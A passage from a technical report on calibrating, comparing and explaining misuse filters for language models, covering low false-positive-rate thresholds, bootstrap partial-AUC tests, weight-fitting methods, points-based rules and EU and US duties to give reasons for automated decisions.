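Some guarantees are too loose to be useful at low FPRs. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses the plain threshold and guarantees an FPR of at most the target plus a margin. For 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln(40) / (2*n*)), where *n* is the number of benign items. With 10,000 items, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so a target of 0.1% would guarantee an FPR of at most about 1.5%. Reducing the margin to 0.05 points would take more than 7 million benign items.

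Assuming the scores follow a particular distribution removes the minimum sample size. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) does this for normally distributed features, with rare diseases as the motivating application. The assumption is riskier for misuse filters because it matters most in the extreme tail, where there is the least data to check it. Suppose 99% of benign exchanges have normally distributed scores, and the other 1% are hard negatives, benign items that resemble harmful ones, with the same score distribution as signal A's harmful exchanges. A threshold calculated from the overall mean and standard deviation for a target FPR of 0.1% would have a true FPR of about 0.2%.

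These guarantees no longer hold if a provider calibrates ten filters on the same benign items and keeps the one that catches the most misuse, because it will tend to pick one whose threshold is too low by luck. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), which is about checking AI reasoning, handles a similar problem by dividing the allowed chance of failure by the number of candidate thresholds. With ten candidates, each is allowed a 0.5% chance of failure instead of 5%, and the minimum number of benign items for a false-positive limit of 0.1% rises from 2,995 to 5,296.

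### Comparing the partial AUC of two filters

A confidence interval for the partial AUC has to account for random variation in both the benign and the harmful scores. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws items at random from the test set with replacement, recomputes the partial AUC, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. By default, *pROC* draws harmful and benign items separately, so that every resample has as many of each as the test set. Its developers found that 2,000 resamples gave a good estimate of only the first significant digit, while 10,000 gave a fair estimate of the second.

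The example predicts which of 141 patients will do badly after a brain haemorrhage. The best predictor, a neurological score, had a mean TPR of 31% over FPRs up to 10%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 50%. The interval is wide partly because at most 14 patients with good outcomes could fall in that range of FPRs.

The bootstrap is least reliable when the range contains very few benign items. With 1,000 benign items and a limit of 0.1%, only the highest-scoring one falls in the range, and about 37% of resamples leave it out. No resample can contain a benign item that scores higher than any in the test set, although live traffic may well contain some. The interval can therefore be much too narrow.

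To compare two filters, the provider should run both on the same items and resample those items together, computing the difference in mean TPR each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended such paired comparisons for language models generally. Pairing makes the comparison more precise because some of the chance variation affects both filters equally and cancels out. If each filter's mean TPR has a standard error of 5 percentage points and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, compared with 7 for two separate test sets. Pairing would help less if the filters gave their highest benign scores to different exchanges. DeLong's test, a faster method for comparing full AUCs, doesn't work for partial ones.

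Ma, Bandos and Gur (2015), in *On the use of partial area under the ROC curve*, found that whether the partial or the full area is better at detecting real differences depends on the shape of the curves. In their simulations of curves that didn't cross, partial areas gave a more powerful comparison when the curves were nearly straight, because the straight parts carry little information about which test is better. When the curves bent more strongly, widening the range of false-positive rates often increased the difference disproportionately, which favoured the full area.

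The partial area did better on real data in Jiang's mammography study. A computer significantly outperformed radiologists on the area where the TPR was at least 90% (*p* = 0.03), but not on the full AUC (*p* = 0.21), according to *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*. A misuse filter that catches blatant requests and guesses at the rest would also have a nearly straight curve after its first steep rise, so partial AUC might detect differences between such filters well. This is less certain at a limit of 0.1%, because so few benign items affect the partial area. *Ready to ROC?* explains how a provider can check beforehand by simulation. The provider generates perhaps 1,000 artificial test sets with an assumed difference between the filters, then counts how often the planned test detects it.

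### Messages, sessions and users

The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per session. If a filter checks every message with an FPR of 0.1% and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, of benign sessions with 50 messages. If it flags either every message in a session or none, the session rate is also 0.1%. The actual session rate is probably between these two, because messages in the same session tend to be about the same thing.

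If sessions have 50 messages and errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per session requires a rate of about 0.002% per message. Calibrating to that rate takes at least 150,000 benign messages, about as much data as 2,995 sessions. The provider may as well score each session by its highest-scoring message and set the threshold on those session scores, which doesn't require the messages to be independent. Alfano and colleagues calibrate on whole sessions because one false flag can interrupt a benign session. The calibration sessions should be about as long as real ones, since longer sessions have more chances of a false flag.

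The right unit for the false-positive rate depends on what happens after a flag. If the filter refuses a single message and the user can carry on, the rate per message may be more useful. If it ends the session or restricts the account, the provider needs the rate per session or per user.

Tong and colleagues list their method's assumption of independent data as a limitation, and messages from one user are rarely independent. Suppose a calibration set has 10,000 messages, 50 from each of 200 users, and flags on two messages from the same user have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1, or 5.9. This makes the 10,000 messages equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones, too few for a false-positive limit of 0.1%. Taking one message per user would restore independence, but it would give someone who writes once a month as much weight as someone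 who writes all day.

Resampling whole conversations, or whole users if each has several conversations, fixes this problem for bootstrap intervals. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups of related items because treating the items as independent underestimates the error. The underestimate can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Cai and Dodd developed methods for partial AUC that allow for correlated observations. Harmful items also need to be resampled by tester if a few testers wrote most of them.

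### Harmful items in the benign data

A harmful exchange mislabelled as benign is likely to score high, so it can be among the few items that determine the threshold. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 items labelled benign in a calibration set are harmful, and the filter scores nine of them above every benign item. A threshold set for a 0.1% FPR would flag the top ten items, only one of which is benign. The true FPR would be about 0.01%, and the filter would miss misuse that it could have caught at the intended rate. This error is larger for a better filter, because it ranks more of the mislabelled items at the top.

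*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the same score distributions as signal A. If 15% of the supposedly benign items are harmful, a threshold with an apparent FPR of 5% has a true FPR of about 0.6%, and the TPR falls from 64% to 30%. Their correction requires experts to state a lower bound on the amount of mislabelling. In their simulations, it didn't reliably keep the FPR under its limit when they replaced that bound with an estimate, even an unbiased one.

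It may be easier to have people recheck the highest-scoring benign items without seeing the scores. Reviewers who know the filter rated an exchange as dangerous may be quicker to call it harmful, and every false alarm relabelled this way makes the FPR look lower than it is.

Providers often use unlabeled ordinary traffic in place of benign data. Kramár and colleagues include random traffic with long inputs in their tests for false positives. Cunningham and colleagues set several thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and also measured flag rates on live traffic. The flag rate includes flags on harmful exchanges, but these hardly matter when misuse is very rare.

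If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the TPR is 80%, harmful exchanges add only 0.0008 percentage points to the flag rate. If one in 1,000 is harmful, they add 0.08 points. In that second case, a provider that lowered the threshold only until the filter flagged 0.05% of traffic would stop too early, with an FPR well below 0.05% and much of the misuse still getting through. In either case the FPR can't be noticeably higher than the flag rate, so using the flag rate in place of the FPR may produce fewer false alarms than intended, but not noticeably more.

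Public conversations are a less dependable substitute for a provider's own traffic. When thresholds were set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier flagged 0.038% of live traffic and the previous system flagged 0.073%. Both rates were below 0.1%, but the previous system's was almost twice the exchange classifier's, so giving two filters the same flag rate on WildChat didn't give them the same rate on live traffic.

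Selecting benign examples from past decisions can cause the opposite error. Bista and colleagues warn that confirmed-legitimate examples aren't a random sample, because many come from events that an earlier filter cleared. Such a set lacks the benign exchanges that the earlier filter scored as most suspicious. If the new filter also gives those exchanges high scores, its threshold will be too low and it will flag more honest users than the provider intended. The provider can avoid this by randomly sampling all traffic before any filter acts on it. It will need a new sample whenever it updates the model or the score.

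## Fitting a linear score for the low false-positive range

A larger calibration set lets a provider catch more misuse with the same score, and better weights can catch more at the same FPR. Teams often choose a linear score's weights by logistic regression, which fits the predicted probability of harm to the training labels without accounting for which FPRs the provider can use. Statisticians have developed methods that choose the weights to maximise partial AUC instead. Whether these methods are worth the extra effort depends mostly on how well a weighted sum of the chosen features can describe the difference between harmful and benign exchanges.

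### When logistic regression is already best

Suppose 2% of harmful exchanges and 0.01% of benign ones have a certain combination of features. The likelihood ratio of that combination is 2% divided by 0.01%, or 200. Flagging it adds 2 percentage points to the TPR and 0.01 points to the FPR. A provider with a fixed FPR limit therefore catches the most misuse by flagging the combinations with the highest ratios first and stopping at the limit. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and the same ranking is best for any limit.

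The probability that an exchange is harmful, given its features, rises with the likelihood ratio, so ranking by that probability gives the same order. Meisner, Carone and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, credit this argument to McIntosh and Pepe (2002). Logistic regression estimates the probability by assuming that its log-odds are a linear score:

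log(P(harmful) / P(benign)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

If that assumption is correct and there is enough training data, ordinary logistic regression already achieves the highest partial AUC that any score, linear or not, can reach with the same features, for every FPR limit. Optimising partial AUC directly can help only when the assumption is wrong.

The assumption holds for normally distributed features that have the same spreads and correlations in harmful and benign exchanges, and for yes-or-no features that are independent of each other within each class. It can easily fail for the invented score with three features. Evidence of permission might matter a great deal when a request names someone else's computer system and hardly at all otherwise, and a plain sum can't express that. A team could fix this by adding a fourth feature, "names someone else's system without evidence of permission",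 which a person can still check.

### Combining signals A and B

For normal features, Su and Liu (1993) worked out the weights that maximise the full AUC:

weights = (Σ₀ + Σ₁)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average feature values of harmful and benign exchanges. Σ₁ and Σ₀ are their covariance matrices, which describe how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features are independent within each class, each weight is the difference in means divided by the sum of the two variances. Signal A then gets a weight of 2 / (1 + 1) = 1. Signal B, whose benign scores spread widely, gets a weight of 2.3 / (2.25 + 0.25) = 0.92.

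Su and Liu also showed that if one covariance matrix is a multiple of the other, a single set of weights is the best linear choice at every FPR. Signals A and B don't meet that condition, because only B's benign scores are more spread out than its harmful ones. With a weight of 1 on A and *w* on B, the TPR at an FPR of *u* is:

TPR(*u*) = Φ((2 + 2.3*w* + √(1 + 2.25*w*²) × Φ⁻¹(*u*)) / √(1 + 0.25*w*²))

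The first square root is the spread of the combined benign scores. The formula multiplies it by Φ⁻¹(*u*), which is −1.3 at an FPR of 10%, −2.3 at 1% and −3.1 at 0.1%. A wide benign spread therefore reduces the TPR more at lower FPR limits, so B should get less weight as the limit falls.

| How the weights are chosen | Weight on B (A = 1) | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
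| A alone | 0 | 0.921 | 37% | 14% |
| Best TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.40 | 0.970 | 58% | 25% |
| Best partial AUC up to 1% | 0.5 | 0.974 | 59% | 24% |
| Best TPR at 1% FPR | 0.57 | 0.976 | 60% | 23% |
| Best partial AUC up to 10% | 0.8 | 0.979 | 58% | 18% |
| Best full AUC | 0.92 | 0.979 | 55% | 15% |
| Logistic regression, equal classes | 1.07 | 0.978 | 52% | 11% |
| Logistic regression, nearly all benign | 0.51 | 0.974 | 59% | 24% |

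With the weights that maximise the full AUC, the score catches about 55% of harmful exchanges at an FPR of 1%. Changing the weights to (1, 0.57) raises this to about 60% and lowers the AUC only from 0.979 to 0.976. At an FPR of 0.1%, the score with the full-AUC weights catches barely more harmful exchanges than signal A alone.

The last two rows both use logistic regression, but with different mixes of harmful and benign training examples. Changing the mix would change only the constant if the logistic model were correct, but it is wrong here, so the weights change too. With equal numbers of each, logistic regression does worse at a 0.1% false-positive rate than signal A alone. As the ratio of benign to harmful examples grows very large, each signal's weight approaches its mean among harmful examples divided by its variance among benign ones, which is 2 for A and 1.02 for B. A score with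 those weights comes within about a percentage point of the best linear score at both false-positive limits. A team that trains on a balanced set could therefore get most of the benefit of direct optimisation by adding benign examples or giving the existing ones more weight.

Adding the square of signal B as a third feature would help even more. The likelihood ratio for B peaks at a score of about 2.6 and then falls, because very high scores on B nearly all belong to benign exchanges. Ranking by the full likelihood ratio catches about 68% of harmful exchanges at an FPR of 1% and 32% at 0.1%, which no weights on A and B alone can match. Logistic regression with the added feature can match it, because the logistic model is then correct.

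### Searching for the weights

The simplest direct method is a search that Pepe and Thompson proposed in 2000. With two features, it gives one a weight of 1 and tries many weights for the other. For each weight, it ranks the training items by their combined score and computes the partial AUC by counting pairs, then keeps the weight with the highest partial AUC. The search assumes nothing about how the features are distributed, but each added feature multiplies the number of evaluations. Trying 201 values per weight takes 201 evaluations for two features, about 8 million for four, and far too many to run for ten.

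Fixing a weight at 1 also assumes that the feature belongs in the score and that higher values mean more danger. Chen and Huang, in *Maximizing Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve for Biomarker Combination*, object to this and instead fix the length of the weight vector. Some restriction is necessary because doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. The objection seems less serious for a misuse filter, because its designers will usually know the right sign for the weight of at least one named feature.

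With more features, an algorithm needs a direction in which to adjust the weights. The partial AUC doesn't provide one, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order. Many methods therefore replace the yes-or-no count for each pair with a smooth function of the difference in scores, such as Φ(difference / *h*). A larger *h* makes the function easier to optimise but moves it further from the true count, so it may lead to different weights.

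*Marker selection via maximizing the partial area under the ROC curve* (Wang and Chang, 2011) combines this kind of smoothing with feature selection. Its wrapper algorithm evaluates features by fitting scores that include them and comparing the partial AUCs. Meisner and colleagues smooth the TPR and the FPR separately, then maximise the TPR while keeping the FPR under a limit. Their method gives a threshold as well as weights, though a provider should still set the final threshold on separate calibration data.

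Normal-theory methods avoid counting pairs. Hsu and Hsueh (2013), in *The linear combinations of biomarkers which maximize the partial area*, and Yu and Park (2015) developed such methods. The method in Hsu, Chang and Hsueh (2014), *Biomarker selection for medical diagnosis using the partial area*, estimates each class's means and covariances and puts them into a general version of the TPR formula above. It then searches for the weights that maximize the average TPR over the chosen FPRs.

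*Combining multiple biomarkers linearly to maximize the partial area* (Bantis, Feng and colleagues, 2018) uses a different expression for the same area and adds a smoothing method for data that isn't normally distributed. In its simulations, logistic regression was more likely to miss the best partial AUC when the two covariance matrices weren't proportional, as with signals A and B.

Normal-theory methods use every benign item to estimate the spread, so a few odd items have less influence than they do when counting pairs. But the result depends on benign scores following a normal curve even in the extreme tail. Yes-or-no features aren't normally distributed, so these methods suit a linear probe better than a short list of named features. Even a probe's benign scores may have a heavier tail than a normal curve because of hard negatives.

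### Pushing down the highest-scoring benign items

Narasimhan and Agarwal adapt the support vector machine, a standard method for fitting classifiers. For the current weights, their algorithm finds the *k* benign items that fall within the FPR limit and compares each with every harmful item. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the harmful item scores at least one point higher. Otherwise it adds the shortfall:

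loss = average over these pairs of max(0, 1 − (harmful score − benign score))

The algorithm changes the weights to reduce the sum of this loss and a penalty on large weights. It then finds the highest-scoring benign items again, since these may have changed. For ranges that start at an FPR of zero, the loss is convex, so any minimum the algorithm finds is the lowest one.

Gerke, Tyekucheva and colleagues (2016), in *Logistic push*, get a similar effect with much simpler software. They run logistic regression but multiply the loss on every benign item by a constant *c*:

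loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−score)) over harmful items + *c* × Σ log(1 + e^(score)) over benign items

Benign items with high scores contribute most to the second sum, so a larger *c* lowers their scores more. The method tries several values of *c* and keeps the one with the highest partial AUC on held-out parts of the training data. It also uses the lasso, a penalty that sets the weights of less useful features to zero. Very large values of *c* give the same weights as training on nearly all benign data, which worked well for signals A and B. Some developers apply a similar idea when they train probes, using a loss that penalises confident false alarms.

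Comparing every harmful item with the top benign ones is slow when there are millions of items. *Large-scale Optimization of Partial AUC in a Range of False Positive Rates* (Yao, Lin and Yang, 2022) uses small random samples instead. Its algorithm keeps a cutoff for each harmful item and updates the weights using only the sampled pairs whose loss is above it. It then moves the cutoff so that the share of benign items whose pair loss is above it is about equal to the false-positive limit. For a range that starts above zero, it subtracts the loss for the lower end from the loss for the upper end, which makes the problem non-convex.

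All of these methods need labelled benign items. A method published in October 2026 needs only labelled harmful items and a sample of unlabelled data. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-Unlabeled Data*, start from the fact that unlabelled data is a mixture of harmful and benign items. With *p* as the harmful share, this gives:

FPR = (flag rate − *p* × TPR) / (1 − *p*)

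The algorithm uses this formula to find the scores that correspond to the chosen FPR limits. It corrects the partial AUC in a similar way, comparing harmful items with unlabelled ones and subtracting the part due to harmful items hidden among the unlabelled ones. Finally, it smooths the corrected partial AUC and adjusts the linear score to increase this smoothed value.

When misuse is much rarer than the FPR limit, a team can skip this correction and treat all traffic as benign. When misuse is more common, the team needs a good estimate of the harmful share, which is hard to get. Kumagai and colleagues' estimates for their eight main data sets ranged from 9.6% to 38.2% when the true share was 20%. The labelled harmful items must also resemble the harmful items in traffic, which is doubtful if testers wrote the labelled ones.

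### How much direct optimisation gains

| Study | Data | FPR | Baseline | Result of the direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narasimhan and Agarwal | 240,249 protein pairs, 85 features | 0–5% and 0–10% | Full-AUC version | Higher in nearly all tests |
| Narasimhan and Agarwal | 4,429 regions of lung scans, 116 features | At 10% | Full-AUC version | TPR of 61.3%, against 58.4% |
| Narasimhan and Agarwal | Five public data sets | 2–5% | Full-AUC version | Higher on two, lower on two, level on one |
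| Gerke and colleagues | Simulated, 506 features | 0–20% | Lasso logistic regression | Average TPR of 62%, against 59% |
| Meisner and colleagues | Simulated, 3 features | At 20% | Logistic regression | TPR of 34%, against 18% |
| Yao and colleagues | Chest X-rays, 1,024 features | 5–50% | Narasimhan and Agarwal's method | Higher for four of five diseases |
| Kumagai and colleagues | Eight data sets, neural networks | 0–10% and 0–20% | Five other methods | Best or level in 31 of 32 cases |

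Only two of these comparisons test a direct method for linear scores against logistic regression, and both use simulated data. Meisner and colleagues found the larger gain in an example they built to show why the target matters. One of its three features is pure noise with a very long tail, and another varies much more among benign items than among harmful ones. Logistic regression had a TPR of 18% at an FPR of 20%, which is worse than guessing.

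Gerke and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They simulated 100 data sets, each with 50 patients and 50 healthy people. Three of the features separated the groups well at low FPRs, three had the same AUC but did worse there, and the other 500 were noise. Logistic push had a higher average TPR than the lasso, but the median was 62% for both, so the lasso did about as well in a typical run and the difference in averages came from runs where it did poorly. Tuning may also explain some of the difference, because the researchers used partial AUC to choose the settings for logistic push but not for the plain lasso. A boosting method that targets partial AUC directly averaged 58.5%, slightly below the lasso.

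The protein data is more like a misuse problem because positives are rare, with only about one protein pair in 600 known to interact in yeast. On this data, direct optimisation helped most when the training set was small, which is encouraging for teams with few harmful examples. The lung-scan gain came from a single split of the data, and a version trained only on FPRs from 5% to 10% did no better than the baseline.

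On the public data sets, the direct methods sometimes did considerably worse than optimising the full AUC. On the a9a census data, the average TPR between FPRs of 2% and 5% was 43% for the full-AUC version, against 27% and 37% for the two direct versions. This may be because the range doesn't start at zero. In that case, Narasimhan and Agarwal's convex loss also counts benign items above the range, while their alternative avoids this but may stop at a local optimum. A filter's range does start at zero, so these results may have little bearing on filters, but they do show that targeting the right range doesn't guarantee better performance there.

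The X-ray study is the closest to a linear probe, because its 1,024 features come from a neural network. However, it shows only that one direct optimiser beat another on a test set of 234 images. Its range also excludes FPRs below 5%, the only ones a filter that refuses requests could use.

Kumagai and colleagues used neural networks throughout, although their method also allows linear scores. Much of its advantage came from accounting for harmful items hidden in the unlabelled data. For handwritten digits with a harmful share of 20%, its average TPR up to an FPR of 10% was 63%, compared with 47% for a method that treated all unlabelled items as benign. An older method that also accounted for hidden harmful items reached 62%.

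None of these experiments used misuse data or an FPR limit below 5%. The case for optimising directly at 0.1% therefore rests mainly on theory and on examples such as signals A and B, which were designed to differ greatly in spread.

### Overfitting to a few benign items

Few benign items affect the partial AUC at a low false-positive limit, so a fit with many features can find weights that lower the scores of those items, and of any that take their place, without doing any better on new traffic. A probe that uses thousands of activations as features could reach a perfect partial AUC on 10,000 benign training items and still perform poorly after deployment.

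Even with only three features, overfitting can inflate the full AUC on the training data. In one of Chen and Huang's simulations, the best possible AUC for a linear score was 0.865. The highest AUC their method found on the training data averaged 0.876 with samples of 100 people and 0.865 with samples of 2,000. The partial AUC would be more vulnerable to overfitting, since it uses far fewer of the benign items.

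Narasimhan and Agarwal prove an upper bound on the gap between training and real performance. The part of the bound that depends on benign data is inversely proportional to the width of the FPR range. Narrowing the range from 10% to 0.1% makes that part 100 times larger, and offsetting the increase would take roughly 10,000 times as much benign data. This is a worst-case bound, so real fits may need much less.

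Fitting a score for a single FPR is harder still. In *Linear Biomarker Combination for Constrained Classification*, Huang and Sanda (2022) studied weights chosen for one required sensitivity or specificity and proved that the error in the weights shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. Logistic regression would need four times as much.

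The usual remedy is to train on a wider range than the filter will use and set the threshold separately, as Narasimhan and Agarwal recommend. For signals A and B, weights that maximise the partial AUC up to an FPR of 1% catch about 24% of harmful exchanges at an FPR of 0.1%, a percentage point below the best possible. That small loss is well worth accepting, because the wider range includes ten times as many benign items as the range up to 0.1%. Extending the range to 10% would include 100 times as many, but the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would fall to 18%. Hard negatives are also valuable in training because they are more likely than other benign items to fall within the range.

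### Local optima, sparsity and signs

The partial AUC can have several local peaks, and an algorithm that only moves uphill may stop at a low one. Hsu and colleagues search from many starting points and keep the best result. Chen and Huang start from the logistic regression weights with heavy smoothing, then reduce the smoothing step by step. Their method is for the full AUC, but it should also work for partial AUC. Convex losses avoid the problem of local peaks, but the weights that minimise them may not give the highest partial AUC.

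A score that people are meant to check should also have few features. In the logistic push simulation, the method included about 5 of the 500 noise features on average, compared with about 12 for the plain lasso and fewer than one for boosting. Hsu and colleagues instead add or remove features one at a time, testing whether each contributes significantly. This takes a lot of computation and suits a moderate number of features.

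Features that look weak alone may still be useful together. *A boosting method for maximizing the partial area under the ROC curve* (Komori and Eguchi, 2010) describes a score built by adding components that each use a single feature. When Narasimhan and Agarwal tried this method on one genetic data set, its average TPR between FPRs of 2% and 5% was 3%, while methods that fitted all the weights together reached 92%. They attribute the failure to each feature having a low partial AUC on its own. But on another data set, the boosting method beat all the others.

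A team can also fix the sign of a weight before fitting, for example by requiring that evidence of permission never raises the score. This makes the score easier to defend and less likely to overfit to the few highest-scoring benign items. But fixing signs can reduce accuracy when features overlap. If a score includes both "asks for attack code" and "asks for working attack code", a negative weight on one may only correct for counting the same evidence twice. Redefining the two features so that they don't overlap is usually better than forcing both weights to be positive.

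### When to try direct optimisation

A team can sensibly start with logistic regression on mostly benign data, using partial AUC to choose the weight on benign items and the strength of any penalty. It should then read the highest-scoring benign items to look for a missing feature, such as a combination of two existing ones. Both steps keep the simplicity of logistic regression, and in the example with signals A and B they gained more than direct optimisation could.

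Direct optimisation is worth trying if some heavily weighted features still vary much more among benign items than among harmful ones, and if the training range contains enough benign items. Ten per weight might be a rough minimum. With a training range up to 1%, that means about 10,000 benign items in total for ten named features, and about a million for a probe with 1,000 activations.

The team should adopt the new weights only if they catch more misuse at the intended FPR on items it did not use for fitting or tuning. It can check this with a paired bootstrap. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the team should keep the logistic regression weights, which are easier to refit when traffic changes.

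## Making the score's reasons open to inspection

A score built from a short list of named features is easier to explain and to refit. Partial AUC doesn't measure how easy a score is to explain, so a team has to judge that separately, starting with who will use the explanation.

### Who needs reasons and what for

A user appealing a block needs a specific reason to dispute. A user who is told that the filter classified the request as concerning someone else's computer system can reply that the system is their own, but wouldn't know to say so if told only that the request "may violate our policies." The user also needs to know whether the filter misclassified the request or correctly applied a broad policy, because someone blocked under a broad policy, such as an honest virologist, has to argue against the policy itself.

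A developer fixing a false alarm needs to see every feature value and weight. The cause may be a wrong value, a poor weight or a missing feature, and each needs a different fix. For example, if a request describes a signed contract for a security test but the filter records no permission, changing the weight on permission would not correct the wrong value.

An outside auditor reviews thousands of decisions to check whether the provider applied its stated rule to everyone alike. The auditor needs the feature values behind each decision and the weights and threshold in force that day. Publishing all of this could make the filter easier to evade, so a provider may reasonably tell users which features counted against them and show the exact numbers only to auditors.

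### Which legal duties reach a misuse filter

The most detailed duty to give reasons is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries. Article 17 (Council of the EU, 2022) requires hosting services to send a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they respond to illegal content or a breach of their terms by removing or hiding a user's content, suspending all or part of the service, or closing an account. The statement must give the facts the provider relied on, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to challenge the decision.

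Article 17 covers a chatbot's filter only if the chatbot is a hosting service. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes hosting services as storing information provided by users at their request. A chatbot that saves conversations arguably does that. But a refusal to answer leaves the user's own message in place, so it may not count as one of the listed restrictions. Closing an account fits the list much better.

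So far the Commission has put ChatGPT in a different category, "very large online search engine", according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that most people don't use the chatbot mainly for web search, and that nobody yet knows whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately. The new duties start in January 2027 and include risk assessments and independent audits, but Vermeulen and Lemoine don't list explaining a refusal to the user among them.

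Articles 14 and 15 apply more clearly, because they cover intermediary services in general, including search engines. OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties for search engines in its transparency reports since 2024. Article 14 requires providers to describe their moderation tools in their terms and to apply restrictions objectively and proportionately. Article 15 requires a yearly report that includes "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. That wording seems to let providers report overall accuracy, which means little when misuse is rare. If 100 exchanges in 10 million are harmful, a filter that flags nothing is 99.999% accurate.

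Article 20 would help a blocked user most. It requires a free complaints system that stays open for at least six months after a decision, with qualified staff supervising the outcome. However, it binds only online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, so it probably doesn't cover private chats. Operators of most misuse filters could still use it as a model, though they aren't required to.

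EU data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company behind the assessment must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but it might be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give that part to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

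The case also shows that a clear explanation can still be wrong. The company had told the customer that it weighted certain personal characteristics equally. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

This right covers decisions that a machine makes alone, using personal data, with legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing one message would rarely qualify, but automatically banning someone from a tool they need for work might. The judgment would then apply directly to the filter. The European Commission proposed changing the underlying rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, a draft compromise in the Council appears to drop that change.

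US lenders have to explain refusals, which makes credit the closest precedent for a points rule. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation, which requires the lender's notice either to state specific reasons or to tell applicants that they have 60 days to request them. The lender then has 30 days to answer a request. Under commentary from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, a lender that decides on an application despite missing information and denies credit can't give "incomplete application" as the reason. A misuse filter that cites only "our policies" would be equally uninformative, but these rules apply to lenders and don't cover misuse filters. The regulation changed in April 2026, but the changes named in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* concern discrimination, not these notices.

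### A points rule on four features

A lender's scorecard gives points for each fact about an applicant. An invented misuse rule could work the same way and flag any request with a total of 5 or more:

| Feature | Points | Flagged request | Passed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for working attack code | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Names a system the user does not own | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Asks for concealment | +2 | +2 | 0 |
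| Describes an authorised test | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | 7 | 3 |

In the flagged request, a user asks for working code to break into a former employer's payroll system and for help hiding the break-in. In the passed request, a consultant asks for working code to test a client's web server and describes the client's written permission.

The contributions show which features decided each outcome. Without the permission, the consultant's request would total 5 and the filter would flag it. The payroll request would still total 5 without the part about hiding, so concealment raised the score but didn't change the outcome. This kind of explanation comes close to what the EU court suggested, because it tells people how different facts would have changed the result.

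Four yes-or-no features have only 16 combinations, so an auditor can list them all. The rule flags four of them. It flags a request for working attack code if the request also has at least one of the other two suspicious features. If the request describes an authorised test, the rule flags it only when all three suspicious features are present. The auditor can also find gaps in the rule. For example, a request for help hiding an intrusion into someone else's system scores 4 and is not flagged if it doesn't ask for code. Whether that is acceptable is a policy question that people can debate without ever having trained a classifier.

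The same simplicity limits the choice of operating point, because the 16 feature combinations produce only eight different totals. If the FPR at a threshold of 5 is too high, the next usable threshold is 7, which flags only requests with all three suspicious features and no authorised test. An operating point between the two would require different points or another feature.

An auditor with a log of feature values can recompute every request's total score, count the flags for each combination of values, and work out how many requests a different threshold would have flagged. To check whether the values were right, the auditor needs the requests themselves, which are private and which the provider may soon delete.

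One of the four features is hard to check even with the request available, because the text may not show who owns the system. "Names a specific system and doesn't claim to own it" would be a better definition, since two people reading the same request could usually agree on whether it applies. It would also make a notice to the user more accurate, because the filter's only information is what the request contains.

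### Words, questions and activations

At 10 million exchanges a day, software has to fill in the feature values. The simplest automatic features are words. A word score adds up a weight for each word or phrase in the request, so anyone can find the words and redo the sum exactly. But a word is poor evidence of purpose. "Exploit" appears in attack requests, software patch notes and essays on labour history. A word score may also have thousands of weights, which makes the whole rule hard to understand even though any one decision is easy to check.

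A language model can answer questions about meaning instead, such as whether a request describes an authorised test. The sum is still as easy to check, but the opaque step is now inside the model. The log might record "asks for concealment: yes" without any reliable account of why the model answered yes. Asking the model to explain its answer helps only a little, because the explanation may not match how it reached the answer.

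For a linear probe, an explanation would be a list of entries such as "activation 2,117 contributed +0.8", which no user would know how to dispute. The probe's weights alone would not show whether it is accurate or whether it relies on trigger words. All of these scores are linear, but the people they affect can make sense of the arithmetic only if the features are named.

### SafetyAnalyst

*SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed example of a score based on a language model's answers. For each request, one small language model lists who could suffer if a chatbot complied, through what kind of harmful action, and with what effects. Another lists benefits in the same way. Both models label each effect with its likelihood, severity and whether it would be immediate. The researchers trained them on 18.5 million such features, which larger models had produced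 for about 19,000 requests.

The system then adds up the effects, and each effect's contribution is a product:

contribution = action weight × likelihood weight × severity weight × immediacy weight

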